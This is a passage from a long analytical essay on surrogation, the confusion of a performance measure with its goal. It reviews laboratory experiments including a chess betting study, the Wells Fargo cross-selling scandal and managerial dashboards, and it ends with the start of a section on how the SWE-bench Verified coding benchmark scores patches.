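Akinyele's bonus group is in the first row, where the two managers look alike. For the other two rows, Choi and colleagues found that managers kept favouring the measure after the incentive was gone, and even when the incentive had changed so that maximising the measure meant giving up money. A purely self-interested manager would have switched. This is the best reason to think that the managers in their experiments were making a mistake and not just doing what they were paid to do.

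It leaves some room for other explanations. A manager who has spent an hour choosing by the survey score may carry on out of habit. Another may infer from the old bonus that the company really cares about the score, and keep using it to do what the company seems to want. This second manager may be wrong about the company but still understand that the score and customer satisfaction are different things.

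A more direct test would ask people what they believe and pay them for being right. Suppose technicians at the help desk work for a month with a bonus for every ticket they close, then return to a fixed wage. A researcher shows them the records of two past shifts, one with many easy tickets and one with a few hard ones, and offers a prize for correctly identifying the shift that left users more satisfied. A technician who was only chasing the bonus has every reason to answer honestly. One who came to see the ticket count as service will pick the busier shift and, if users valued the hard repairs more, miss the prize. Comparing these technicians with a group that never had the bonus would show whether it changed their beliefs. An experiment built around chess uses a similar design.

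### A measure with no pay attached

If attribute substitution causes surrogation, surrogation should not require pay tied to the measure. In the happiness survey, the earlier question about dates was enough to bring dating to the students' minds without any payment. Seeing a figure on a screen might bring a measure to a manager's mind in the same way.

Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022) examined this possibility in *Surrogation fundamentals*. An earlier version of the paper, *Surrogation*, is the source of the finding mentioned earlier that managers can surrogate on a measure with no pay attached. Managers surrogated even though they knew that the measure counted the same as others in setting their pay. The paper also supports the theory that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart.

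Bill Tayler of Brigham Young University, who worked on both this research and the 2012 experiments, gives an example from family life in *Making your numbers* (Voyles, 2023). A child comes home with straight As and Tayler is delighted, but the classes may have been too easy, and a child with Bs in harder classes may be learning more. The parent gains nothing by overrating the As. Tayler thinks incentives make surrogation worse, but that people will fixate on a number once they know somebody is collecting it.

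Removing the pay incentive answers the simplest form of the self-interest objection, but a measure can still influence decisions in two other ways that involve no mistake. First, it can hint at what the employer wants. Staff who learn that head office has begun to track the length of phone calls may reasonably conclude that it wants shorter calls. Telling them that the figure has no special weight makes this conclusion less reasonable, but some will still draw it, since companies usually have a reason for collecting figures.

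Second, a measure provides information. A manager who sees a survey score knows more about customers than one who doesn't, and should decide differently. A difference in decisions between people with and without a measure is therefore weak evidence of surrogation by itself. Surrogation requires that people rely on the measure more than is justified. The careful buyer in the earlier benchmark example relied on the score too, but discounted it first. An experiment also needs a standard for how much reliance is justified. For instance, it could tell participants what the measure omits, then give them a choice where one option is better for the goal but worse on the measure.

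### Slower answers and brain activity

The claim about mental effort led the researchers to brain imaging. In *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (*Management Science*, 2024), Black, Tayler and three colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of brain activity. They scanned people as they processed phrases naming measures and phrases naming strategic objectives. They also compared concrete words, such as "hammer", with abstract ones, such as "justice".

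Brain regions that were more active for concrete words than for abstract ones were also more active for measures than for strategies, and regions that were less active for concrete words were also less active for measures. This fits the first two conditions for substitution. If the brain handles "survey score" somewhat as it handles "hammer", and "customer satisfaction" somewhat as it handles "justice", the score should be easier to bring to mind. This support is indirect because a person can process two phrases differently without mistaking one for the other, as most people do with "hammer" and "justice".

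As already mentioned, the study also linked slower responses with more brain activity to less surrogation. The researchers take this to confirm that more mental involvement can reduce surrogation. Tayler told Voyles that watching a number move takes less energy than thinking about why you want it to move.

The association is not enough to establish that conclusion. The researchers controlled which phrases people saw, so they can tell what effect the phrases had, but they did not control how hard each person thought. People who thought longer may have differed in other ways, for example by being more conscientious or knowing more about business, and those differences could explain both the slow answers and the low surrogation. Causation could also run the other way. Someone who already sees that the score and the goal point to different choices needs time to resolve the conflict. In that case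 the slow answer is a result of not having surrogated, and making other people slow down would not reduce their surrogation.

The CAST trial, in which suppressing extra heartbeats led to more deaths, shows the danger of skipping this step. Slow answers may be a better guide than extra heartbeats were, but finding out would take an experiment that changes how long people think. Researchers could give everyone the same business case and survey score, then randomly assign half to answer within ten seconds and half to wait two minutes before answering. If those who waited surrogated less, that would show that the extra time helps.

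Much of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Tayler's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists the 2012 paper on pay, the 2022 paper on measures without pay and the imaging study. Such overlap is common in a young field and doesn't make the results wrong. But researchers in one circle tend to share tasks and ways of scoring surrogation, so a flaw in a shared method could affect several papers. Akinyele, at the University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, provides a result from outside the circle, but it comes from the version of the experiment in which self-interest explains the results as well as surrogation does.

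## Experiments on lasting belief and on what reduces surrogation

Bentley (2019), in *Decreasing Operational Distortion and Surrogation Through Narrative Reporting*, used chess to test whether people keep favouring a measure after they are no longer rewarded for it. Chess has something close to a right answer, so researchers can tell when a player relies on the measure too much.

### Two ways to score a chess position

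Chess players can quickly estimate who is ahead by adding up the value of each side's pieces. By convention a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The material count is the difference between the two sides' totals, and it ignores where the pieces stand. A player can be level on material and still be losing badly, for instance because their king is unprotected.

Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions, produce a score that is a better guide to who will win than the material count. The score starts from the pieces but also allows for their positions, such as which side controls the board and which has the sounder defence. People use the material count more because they can work it out in their heads.

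Bentley needed positions in which the engine score and the material count disagree. An article Bentley co-wrote in Strategic Finance gives two examples. One position has an engine score of 4.34 and a material count of 4, so the leading side's advantage comes almost entirely from extra pieces. The other has an engine score of 4.36 and a material count of 0, so the advantage comes only from where the pieces stand. The leading side is about equally likely to win either game, so an experienced player should bet about the same amount on both.

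Bentley's measure of bias is the average bet on games of the material kind minus the average bet on games of the strategic kind. A simple model shows what this picks up. Suppose a player's bet on the leading side is

bet = b + e × (engine score) + m × (material count),

where b is a fixed amount, e is how much the player adds for each point of real advantage, and m is how much they add for each point of material on top of that. The engine score already includes the value of the pieces, so a perfect judge of chess would have an m of zero. For the two sample positions, the difference between the bets is

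e × (4.34 − 4.36) + m × (4 − 0) = 4m − 0.02e.

The second term is tiny, so the difference is about four times the extra weight on material. A player who bets 20 cents more on the material game therefore adds about 5 cents too much for each point of material.

Some bias is reasonable even in a player who understands chess well. Players rarely miscount pieces, but they do misjudge positions, so a cautious player will bet less on a positional advantage they may have imagined. The important measure is therefore how each player's bias changes with the circumstances.

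### Three rounds of bets

Bentley recruited experienced chess players and assigned some to be employees and others to be bosses. In each of three phases, the employees studied ten boards and the material count for each, bet on white or black, and wrote a few sentences explaining each bet. In the first phase they bet for themselves. In the second they bet on behalf of a boss, who compared four employees at a time and divided a bonus among them. In the third they bet for themselves again.

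The boss saw the bets and the material counts, but not the boards, the engine scores or the results of the games. An employee could therefore make an excellent large bet on a game with a material count of 0, and it would look to the boss like a gamble on an even game.

One group of employees knew the boss would read their explanations, and the other knew the boss would not. The boss could not check an explanation against the board.

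Three imaginary players show how to read the phases. The figures, which are invented, give each player's bias in cents.

| Player | Betting for self | Betting for the boss | Betting for self again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores how the bets will look | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Plays up to the boss, then stops | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Plays up to the boss and comes to believe in the count | 5 | 25 | 15 |

The rise from 5 to 25 is operational distortion, because the player makes worse bets to look good on the count. The 10 cents that remain at the end are the sign of surrogation.

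The employees who could not explain themselves behaved like the player in the bottom row. Their bias rose when they bet for the boss and had not returned to its old level when they bet for themselves again. The employees whose explanations reached the boss behaved much more like the player in the top row, and their bias stayed about the same when the boss was judging them. Strategic Finance reports that this group did not surrogate at all, but Bentley's research paper claims only that they surrogated less.

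### Belief, habit or fatigue

In the third phase, players had no boss to impress and could make the most money by backing the likely winner. Those who still overrated material were giving up money, so self-interest can't explain why they did it.

Using chess also answers the objection that people keep following a measure because they think their employer still wants them to. Experienced players know that a boss's opinion of a bet can't change who wins a game.

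Tiredness after twenty boards is also unlikely to explain why players drifted towards counting pieces. The players whose explanations the boss read had studied as many boards and written about as many bets, but they did not drift towards the count in the same way.

Habit is harder to exclude. After betting by the count for ten boards, a player may keep doing so for a while without having changed their beliefs about chess. The players' written explanations are slight evidence against this. In the third phase, players whose explanations had gone to the boss were more likely to write about aspects of the game that the count leaves out, so the groups differed in what they were attending to as well as in the size of their bets. But a player who doesn't mention an exposed king may still believe it is a weakness. Asking players to estimate each side's chance of winning, with a prize for accuracy,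 would measure their beliefs more directly.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts. The third phase was part of the same experiment and only ten boards long, so it doesn't show whether the players still overrated material a week later, after a few ordinary games in which doing so hurt their results. This limits the support for Strategic Finance's conclusion that it is "very hard to remove the bias" once incentives are in place.

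### Why acting on a measure might lead to believing in it

Bentley attributes the lasting bias to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with what they do. People can relieve it by changing a belief. The psychologist Leon Festinger developed the theory in the 1950s, partly by following the Seekers, a group that expected the earth to be destroyed. When the earth survived, the Seekers decided that they had saved it and told as many people as they could, according to *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018).

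FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* describes the classic laboratory demonstration, which Festinger and James Carlsmith published in 1959. They gave students a boring task, then paid some of them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person that it was fun. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. The larger payment was an obvious reason to lie, but the students paid $1 had no such excuse and seem to have decided that the task hadn't been so dull after all.

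Similarly, a chess player may bet by the piece count to please the boss while knowing that position matters. The player may then justify those bets by coming to believe that material decides most games anyway. A player who can write "black is level on pieces but the king is trapped" has less need to make the bad bet, and so has less to justify afterwards.

With dissonance, people first change their conduct to suit the measure and then change their beliefs to match, whereas in attribute substitution the mistake comes first and leads to the conduct.

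Neither dissonance nor substitution explains every case. Dissonance can't explain the help-desk supervisor on a fixed salary, who never gamed the ticket count and has nothing to justify. It also doesn't easily explain why Black and colleagues found that managers surrogated on a measure that carried no special weight in their pay. Substitution doesn't fully explain the results for the chess players. Both groups saw the material count on every board and had to stop and write about every bet, so they should have ended up equally biased if seeing the number were the whole cause.

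A defender of the substitution account could reply that the count mattered more to players who had nothing else to show the boss, and that they still had it in mind afterwards. People may also think harder when they write for a reader, which should reduce substitution.

Varying the size of the bonus would help to settle this, provided that small and large bonuses led players to bet by the count to the same extent. A large bonus draws more attention to the count, so substitution predicts that it would leave more lasting bias than a small one. Dissonance predicts less, because players with a large bonus, like the students with $20, can tell themselves they did it for the money.

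### People who like to be consistent

Bentley's main evidence for dissonance is a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency, which psychologists measure with a questionnaire. If people surrogate to escape inconsistency, those who find inconsistency unpleasant should do it more. Substitution gives no particular reason to expect this difference.

This supports dissonance but does not rule out habit as an explanation, because a person who likes to be consistent may keep betting the way they bet ten minutes ago. Bentley also could not assign the preference for consistency at random, so people who have it may differ from others in other ways that affect their bets.

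Bentley also traces part of the lasting bias to the earlier distortion, as the theory requires. That step needs care, because a statistical error has already damaged one branch of dissonance research, the free-choice experiments. In these, people rate several items, choose between two they rated about equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up. Chen and Risen pointed out that a choice reveals preferences the first rating missed, so the ratings would move apart even if nobody changed their mind. The chess experiment more closely resembles induced-compliance experiments, in which people act against their views for a reward, and *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* notes that the error does not affect those.

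A correlation between how much players distorted and how much they surrogated would be poor evidence that one caused the other, unless the analysis allowed for the measurement error the two share. Ten boards give only a rough reading of a player's bias, and both changes are measured from the first reading. Distortion is the second reading minus the first, and surrogation is the third minus the first. Suppose that no player's true bias ever changes and that the reading in each phase has an independent random error of the same variance, v. Each difference then has a variance of 2v, and the shared error in the first reading gives them a covariance of v, so their correlation is v/2v, or 0.5. The comparison between the two groups avoids this problem because it doesn't relate one change to the other.

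### Letting people explain themselves

The practical remedy in the chess experiment is narrative reporting, in which people explain their decisions to whoever judges them. At the help desk, technicians could send their supervisor a short note at the end of each shift. A technician who closed only two tickets could write that one was a server failure nobody else knew how to fix. Strategic Finance adds that managers may learn from such notes about problems that no measure covers. Because the notes take time to write and read, the magazine suggests that companies without time for them all year round at least use them when introducing a new measure.

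The explanations worked, which is a little surprising because the boss could not check them, and a player who had bet carelessly could have invented a clever reason. The players evidently expected the boss to take some notice of the explanations anyway.

Two features of the experiment may have helped. The bosses were experienced chess players themselves, so they could tell whether an explanation made sense. A supervisor who knows nothing about servers would find that harder. The players also worked for the boss for only ten boards. Over a year, technicians would learn which explanations their supervisor liked, and some would write those whether or not they were true. The experiment does show that the audience matters, since everybody wrote explanations and only the players whose boss would read them kept their bets steady.

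### Choosing a strategy and discussing it

Choi and colleagues (2013) looked for a remedy at an earlier stage, when a company chooses its strategy. They found that managers who took part in selecting the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy, which is a large part of selecting one, did not reduce surrogation.

Discussing the goal had no detectable effect, which is surprising if people surrogate because the measure comes to mind more easily than the goal. Dissonance may explain this result. A manager who has chosen "solve the hard problems" over "answer everyone quickly" would feel inconsistent chasing quick tickets the next day, whereas one who has only discussed the options has made no commitment to contradict. This explanation is a guess, and failing to find an effect of deliberation doesn't show that there is none.

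Choi and colleagues write that involvement in the actual choice of strategy appears to be both necessary and sufficient to mitigate surrogation. "Necessary" can only mean that discussion, the other kind of involvement they tested, was not enough, because other things also reduced surrogation. The chess players chose no strategy, yet explaining their bets reduced their surrogation, and Choi and colleagues had earlier found less surrogation when pay depended on several measures.

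The managers in the experiment chose the strategy, not the measures, so the result does not support Akinyele's summary that managers must take part in choosing strategy measures. Helping to decide that the desk will count closed tickets is different from helping to decide what the desk is for, and could even make people more attached to the count. Also, in most companies only a few senior people choose the strategy, while everyone below them works with the measures.

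### Letting managers change their measures

Wang, Cheng and Chang (2023), in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation*, tested whether managers surrogate less when they may adapt their measures, and whether it matters how fast the business environment is changing. Managers made decisions about investing in new products, and the experiment covered all four combinations of flexible or fixed measures and a changing or stable environment.

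In UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, the three researchers illustrate the idea with a car company that wants to be innovative and measures this by counting the new features in each model. Its managers may pack the cars with gadgets and overlook other kinds of innovation. If customers begin to care more about after-sales service, managers with flexible measures can add a measure of new services. The researchers think this flexibility helps because being able to change a measure prompts managers to ask whether it is still a good one, which reminds them that the measure and the strategy are different.

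Wang and colleagues found that flexibility led to a significant reduction in surrogation only when the environment was more dynamic and when investment decisions had opportunity costs, meaning that choosing one investment ruled out another. This fits their explanation fairly well. In a stable business, a manager has little reason to revisit last year's measures, so being allowed to change them prompts no new thinking. The advice in UNSW BusinessThink is broader than the finding, since it recommends more flexibility to organisations in general and omits the condition about opportunity costs.

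Permission to change a measure seems to reduce surrogation in a way that a flexible atmosphere does not. Akinyele's participants made much the same choices under an easy-going city council as under a rigid one, but the easy-going council never invited them to change how their work was measured. However, a manager who is allowed to rewrite a measure can also make it easier to hit, so a company that gives this permission might reduce honest confusion between the measure and the goal but increase deliberate distortion.

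Some companies rely on constant reminders instead. In FM magazine's *Ways managers can use company values to frame performance metrics*, Breda Sweeney and Patricia Martyn, writing with Anne Lillis, describe two medical device firms they studied. One firm opens its formal events with its mission and shows videos of patients at staff meetings, and its managers talk about defects as dangers to somebody's mother or brother. These reminders could plausibly help keep managers from confusing the defect rate with patient safety, but the research did not test for surrogation, and two case studies can't show what the same managers would have thought without the videos.

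### How far the laboratory evidence reaches

These experiments cannot be used to rank the remedies, because they used different tasks and different ways of scoring surrogation. They don't show, for example, whether a technician's note to the supervisor would reduce surrogation more than a say in the strategy would. They show that each remedy can reduce surrogation, but not whether it would be worth the money and effort it would take.

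Surrogation is unusually easy to detect in chess because an engine can evaluate how good a position really is. Companies have no equivalent for customer satisfaction. With nothing to correct them, managers may surrogate more than the chess players did, and their surrogation will be harder to prove.

The researchers are also not fully independent of one another. Bentley's curriculum vitae (2023) lists a master's degree from Brigham Young University, where Tayler works, and five years at Cornell as research assistant to Robert Bloomfield. Bloomfield had suggested the link between surrogation and dissonance before Bentley published the chess experiment. A replication by people with no stake in either theory would therefore be valuable. Wang and colleagues, who work at two universities in Sydney, are a separate group, but they studied a different question.

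The tasks were short, and this limitation is the hardest to judge because it could bias the results in either direction. A help-desk technician may spend years trying to close tickets, and so have far more to justify than someone who has made ten bets. But the technician also meets angry users whose problems nobody fixed, which may correct a mistaken belief that would go unchallenged in a short experiment.

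## Case reports and field studies from companies

Unlike the participants in the chess experiment, who could not lose their jobs over a bad bet, many employees at the American bank Wells Fargo feared dismissal if they missed their sales targets. Employees chased these targets for more than a decade, and some opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. Several management writers treat the scandal as a case of surrogation. The bank's internal records help show who, if anyone, had confused the measure with the goal.

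### The cross-selling count

Wells Fargo's stated aim was to build long-term relationships with its customers. It measured this by the cross-sell count, the average number of products, such as savings accounts and credit cards, that a customer household held. This was reasonable, since people who keep their savings and mortgage at one bank are probably fairly happy with it. The target was eight products, and Markovitz Consulting's *The road to hell is paved with metrics* gives the slogan as "Eight is great". The programme began as "GR-8" at Norwest, which merged with Wells Fargo in 1998.

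Much of the evidence comes from Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The board's independent directors hired a law firm, which conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The directors had a reason to blame the executives, and Bloxham (2017) complained in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that they largely ignored the board's own role. The emails quoted in the report are better evidence than its conclusions, although the directors chose which ones to include.

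Head office set sales goals each year and passed them down to regions and branches. People at the bank called these "50/50 plans" because executives expected only half the regions to meet them. Employees could check their scorecards daily, and regular "Motivator" reports ranked districts against each other. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed a gauntlet, and other managers ran through it to a whiteboard to report their sales. In early 2012, bankers could also earn a quarterly bonus of $250 for making about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for making 13.

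Some employees met their goals by opening accounts without customers' permission. Because an empty account might not count, some also moved a customer's money into the new account to make it look used. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the bank's own analysis found more than two million accounts that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations between January 2011 and March 2016.

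In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million to two federal regulators and the city and county of Los Angeles. In 2020 it agreed to pay another $3 billion. It also admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft, according to Paul, Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*. The board cancelled or took back more than $180 million of senior leaders' pay.

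The suspect accounts hardly affected the cross-sell count. Consultants recalculated it for 2011 to 2015 without the accounts that had never held money, and the figure for the end of 2013, for example, fell from 6.16 to 6.14. When they also removed the other suspect accounts and credit cards, the total drop was never more than 0.04 in any quarter, or less than 1 per cent. One reason is that the bank usually closed empty accounts automatically within 60 to 90 days. The recalculated count still included products that customers agreed to and used a little but didn't need, so the full inflation was probably larger. As Campbell's law predicts, the pressure harmed the activity being measured, but an executive who watched only the count could not have seen the fraud in it.

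### Harris and Tayler's reading

The best-known account of the Wells Fargo case as surrogation is Harris and Tayler's 2019 Harvard Business Review article, *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business*. Harris and Tayler argue that the bank lost sight of customer relationships and replaced them with the cross-selling metric. Michael Schrage quotes their verdict that "the real source of Wells Fargo's problems was measurement" in his MIT Sloan Management Review reply, *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*.

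*Preventing Metrics from Replacing Your Strategy*, from NC State's ERM Initiative, summarises Harris and Tayler's conditions for surrogation, which are much the same as those for attribute substitution. Wells Fargo had an abstract strategy and a clear metric, but showing that employees mistook the metric for the strategy requires evidence about what they thought. Harris and Tayler's own wording counts against this interpretation, because they write that employees "rationally responded" to daily tracking by maximising sales. An employee who does that has correctly understood what the bank rewards, so the behaviour is operational distortion, which requires no false belief.

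### What the branch staff knew

Most of the evidence about Wells Fargo's branch staff suggests they cheated out of fear. In 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations group reported that employees felt they could not meet their goals without cheating, and that the incentive to cheat came from "the fear of losing their jobs". In 2010, an employee told senior executives that "the noose around our necks" had tightened, according to The Nation's *Wells Fargo reaches $3 billion settlement with DOJ, SEC over fake-accounts scandal*.

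The law firm also read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in a dismissal or resignation. Most of the dismissed employees admitted what they had done, and they often blamed sales pressure but seldom the bonus. People who have been caught have a reason to blame their bosses, so their actions are better evidence than their explanations. Some entered false phone numbers so that the bank could not survey customers who might complain. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, which the manager probably did not see as a deep banking relationship.

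These records cover only people who broke the rules and were caught. They would not include a banker who sincerely thought that a second checking account would bring a customer closer to the bank and who got the customer's signature. Surrogation may therefore have been common among such bankers without appearing in the records.

The case also shows the limits of paying people on several measures, a remedy that worked in the laboratory. Bankers could earn bonuses for daily profit and customer experience as well as sales, and sales made up only a third of the bonus requirements for district managers. From 2010, district managers could also lose part of their bonus if fewer than 85 per cent of new accounts had money in them. Some bankers responded by moving customers' money around, and others protected their survey scores with the false phone numbers. The head of the Arizona region told a district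 manager to think of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". Using several measures may help people remember that none of them is the goal, but people who already know that can still game each one.

### What the executives believed

In 2004 Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, warned John Stumpf, the future chief executive, by email that a bank looking at only one metric was inviting "low value, unfunded bad cross sell". Matthew Raphaelson, who was responsible for the sales goals, thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. Managers called the poor ones "slippage" and accepted them as part of doing business.

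The people at Wells Fargo who talked about slippage could tell useful accounts from useless ones and had decided how many useless ones to tolerate. They also had a motive, since the Department of Justice states that growth in cross-selling affected some executives' pay. The bank also cited the count to investors as proof that its strategy was working. ThinkAdvisor's *Wells Fargo to Pay $3B to DOJ, SEC Over Fake Accounts* (2020) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded the bank wanted investors to keep relying on the number even though unused and unneeded accounts inflated it. If so, somebody at the bank knew the number was misleading.

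Tolstedt may have lost sight of the distinction after 2004. The chess players stayed biased after they had bet to please a boss, and Tolstedt had received years of praise for the bank's sales. But she declined to be interviewed, and the emails that the directors quote don't show whether this happened.

Stumpf is a more likely case of surrogation, though mainly with a different measure, the share of employees dismissed for sales violations. In 2013 he learned that the bank was dismissing about 1 per cent of branch-network employees a year for such violations, and concluded that the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. The figure counts only people who were caught. If investigators caught one offender in five, the true share of offenders would be 5 per cent. Raphaelson made the same mistake, writing that the low figure showed that employees were "significantly more ethical than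 the general population".

In May 2015, Stumpf repeated the 1 per cent figure in an email to a colleague and added that about two-thirds of those dismissed had only gamed the monitoring, for instance by changing phone numbers. Yet he also took good customer surveys as a sign that Tolstedt was leading well. Someone who distinguished the surveys from customer satisfaction should have seen that false phone numbers made the surveys less trustworthy. Stumpf had much pay and reputation at stake, so this may have been wishful thinking, but the mistake looks sincere because the email was private and he insisted in it that "right will win and we are right".

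The bank's auditors, who did not sell accounts themselves, made a similar judgement. In December 2013 they rated the system for detecting sales violations "Effective" because it found violations and the bank dismissed the people responsible. They did not interview bankers about why the violations kept happening. This resembles Akinyele's example of auditors who mistake a completed audit programme for a good audit. But the bank's auditors said that finding root causes was the business's job, so they may have been keeping to a narrow task.

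Knowing distortion therefore fits the branch staff who broke the rules and, fairly well, the executives who set the goals. Surrogation best fits the people further away, who judged the bank's honesty by its dismissal rate and its controls.

### Dashboards that managers are meant to follow

Some executives prefer their staff to think only about the measure, whereas Wells Fargo's leaders said they wanted staff to think about customers' needs. In *Synthesizing enterprise data to strategically align performance*, Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020) interviewed 27 managers about dashboards, the screens that show a company's main performance figures. They concluded that executives intentionally design dashboards to achieve surrogation.

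*The Diffusion Of Digital Dashboards* (Reinking, 2013), an earlier version of the study, explains why. Banks want good credit quality, meaning borrowers who will repay, but the idea is complicated, so executives turn it into figures such as the borrower's cash flow and personal credit score. Lending managers then approve loans by those figures. One manager at a multinational financial firm asked how much time anyone should spend discussing something as "wafflely" as credit quality. The same manager described an office clerk in Japan who doesn't care about a strategy devised in New York but does care about getting each trade ticket right, because mistakes lower the clerk's score. Fewer mistakes mean lower costs, which was the strategy's aim.

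The clerk may not have surrogated, though. Someone can check tickets carefully without believing that correct tickets are the same as low costs, or without having heard of the strategy. Reinking counts such cases as surrogation, but did not test in the interviews whether operational staff held a mistaken belief. Reinking also chose the participants partly for convenience, and seven of the 27 did not use a dashboard.

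Reinking, Arnold and Sutton (2020) surveyed 323 managers for *Synthesizing enterprise data through digital dashboards to strategically align performance*, and suggest that intentional surrogation "may have beneficial effects at the lower operational levels". But the evidence for these benefits is the managers' own impressions of how well they and their companies perform. Such impressions can be wrong, and many Wells Fargo executives would have given very favourable answers to a survey like this before 2013.

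### When deliberate surrogation could pay

Still, thinking about the real goal takes time, and sometimes it isn't worth the trouble. Suppose it costs a bank $50 for a loan officer to think through an application instead of following a formula (the figures are invented). The formula is wrong for 2 per cent of loans, each error costs $2,000, and careful thought would catch half the errors. Thinking then saves

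0.5 × 0.02 × $2,000 = $20 per loan,

which is less than it costs, so the bank does better if officers just follow the formula.

That answer assumes the formula stays wrong for only 2 per cent of loans. If officers start coaching applicants to pass, and the formula becomes wrong for 10 per cent, careful thought saves $100 per loan and is worth paying for. Deliberate surrogation is therefore safest where mistakes are easy to correct and staff have few ways to move the measure without doing the job, as with trade tickets that a colleague can check. Somebody senior also has to remember what the measure stands for, compare it regularly with the real outcome and change it when the two diverge. Wells Fargo's bankers had many ways to raise their sales without helping anyone, and senior leaders dismissed the regional managers' complaints as attempts to negotiate lower goals.

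Even where these conditions hold, they mainly justify asking staff to follow a rule. An officer who follows the formula while knowing its limits saves the same $50, and can still warn the bank when bad borrowers begin to pass. A mistaken belief would need to bring some further advantage, as it might if officers who knew the limits kept overriding the formula and did worse as a result. There is a hint of this in a separate survey of 391 managers in Reinking's dissertation. When dashboards followed the company's strategy, managers who could change them more freely reported a worse environment for making decisions. This seems to conflict with the finding by Wang and colleagues that freedom to change measures can reduce surrogation. The two results are compatible if a manager who surrogates on a good measure sometimes makes better decisions than one who picks a worse measure.

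### Schrage's defence of metrics

Schrage thinks Harris and Tayler are wrong to blame the metric. He argues that leaders at Wells Fargo chose to set impossible goals and threaten people's jobs, and that measuring sales did not oblige them to. He compares blaming the metric to blaming scales for obesity. Good leaders, in his view, put more effort into their metrics. When the Chinese company Alibaba launched its shopping site Taobao, the main target was to create a million jobs, and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, threatened to penalise the managers if revenue went above a set level.

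Schrage is largely right about the branch staff. They were afraid of missing their goals, and they would have had little reason to invent accounts if the bank had counted products without setting goals. The directors reached much the same conclusion, and the bank abolished the goals.

But Schrage's argument does not explain the experiments in which managers surrogated on a measure with no special weight in their pay, or kept favouring a measure after the incentive had gone. Better incentives would not have corrected Stumpf's reading of the 1 per cent figure either. Schrage advises leaders to bring their metrics closer to their strategy, but to do that they must see where the two differ, and surrogation is the loss of that ability. Schrage even writes approvingly that at the most effective digital companies the indicators "are their strategy". That may work at Amazon while the indicators are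 good, but nobody will notice when they stop being good.

Schrage also points out that formulas have beaten expert judgement in many studies since the 1950s. Those studies compared predictions with what later happened. Unlike a banker with a sales target, the people in them usually had no reason to change their behaviour to suit the formula.

### What fourteen years of records can show

Company cases can show what happens when thousands of jobs are at risk and a measure stays in use for years, which no experiment could do. Wells Fargo set up its first task force on sales abuses in 2002 but did not drop its sales goals until 2016. Investigators counted 63 cases of sales gaming in 2000 and projected 680 for 2004. Allegations of sales misconduct rose from 288 in one quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013. Over a period this long, a company can see a measure's side effects, punish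 people for them and still keep the measure.

It is harder to say what would have happened without the targets. The share of new accounts with money in them fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012 as the goals became harder to meet, then rose above 95 per cent by 2016 after the bank eased them. But the bank also watched its staff more closely after the Los Angeles Times exposed the abuses in 2013, so either change may have caused the improvement. January offers a better comparison, because the bank raised daily sales targets each January for a campaign called "Jump into January". In every year from 2008, the share of funded accounts was lower in January than the monthly average. Customers may also behave differently after Christmas, but a dip that returns each year with the higher targets is fairly good evidence that the targets lowered the quality of sales.

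The records are weakest as evidence of what employees believed. The end of the sales goals in October 2016 could have been used to run a prize test like the one suggested for the help desk, with branch managers judging which of two branches had the stronger customer relationships. Managers who had sold only out of fear would no longer have had a reason to favour the product count. Interviews held after the scandal are a poor substitute, because junior staff had good reason to say they had been frightened and executives had good reason to say they had not known.

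## Audits that compare coding benchmark scores with usable code

An experienced programmer can read computer code and decide whether to use it, whereas Wells Fargo had no direct way to check whether a household with six products had a good relationship with the bank. In 2025 and 2026, several groups examined SWE-bench Verified, then the standard test of AI coding ability, and some had programmers judge whether the models' code was usable. Such audits can measure the gap between a score and its construct more precisely than company records allow, but they can't show what the people who quoted the scores believed.

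### A bug report, a patch and hidden tests

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Users report bugs there, somebody writes a fix, and the project's maintainers merge it into the code if they are satisfied with it.

Each task recreates one such episode. The model receives the bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. It can search and edit the files, then submits a set of changes, called a patch. A scoring program runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass, which catches patches that break something else. The patch counts as a solution only if it passes every test. The new tests come from the same contribution as the original fix, so their author wrote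 them to check that fix and not every possible solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) says the company created the Verified version in 2024 because some of the original tests rejected correct fixes and some task descriptions were too vague. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and the company kept 500. Developers then began quoting scores on these tasks when they released new models.

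The tasks in SWE-bench Verified cover only part of what programmers do. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, note that nearly half of the tasks come from a single project, the web framework Django. Reviewers had estimated that an experienced engineer could finish about 90 per cent of them in under an hour. The score also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools. Claude 3.7's score rose from 62.3 to 70.2 per cent with a custom scaffold. Brand and Denain conclude that a very high score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects, which is a narrower skill than programming in general.

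### Tests that reject good work

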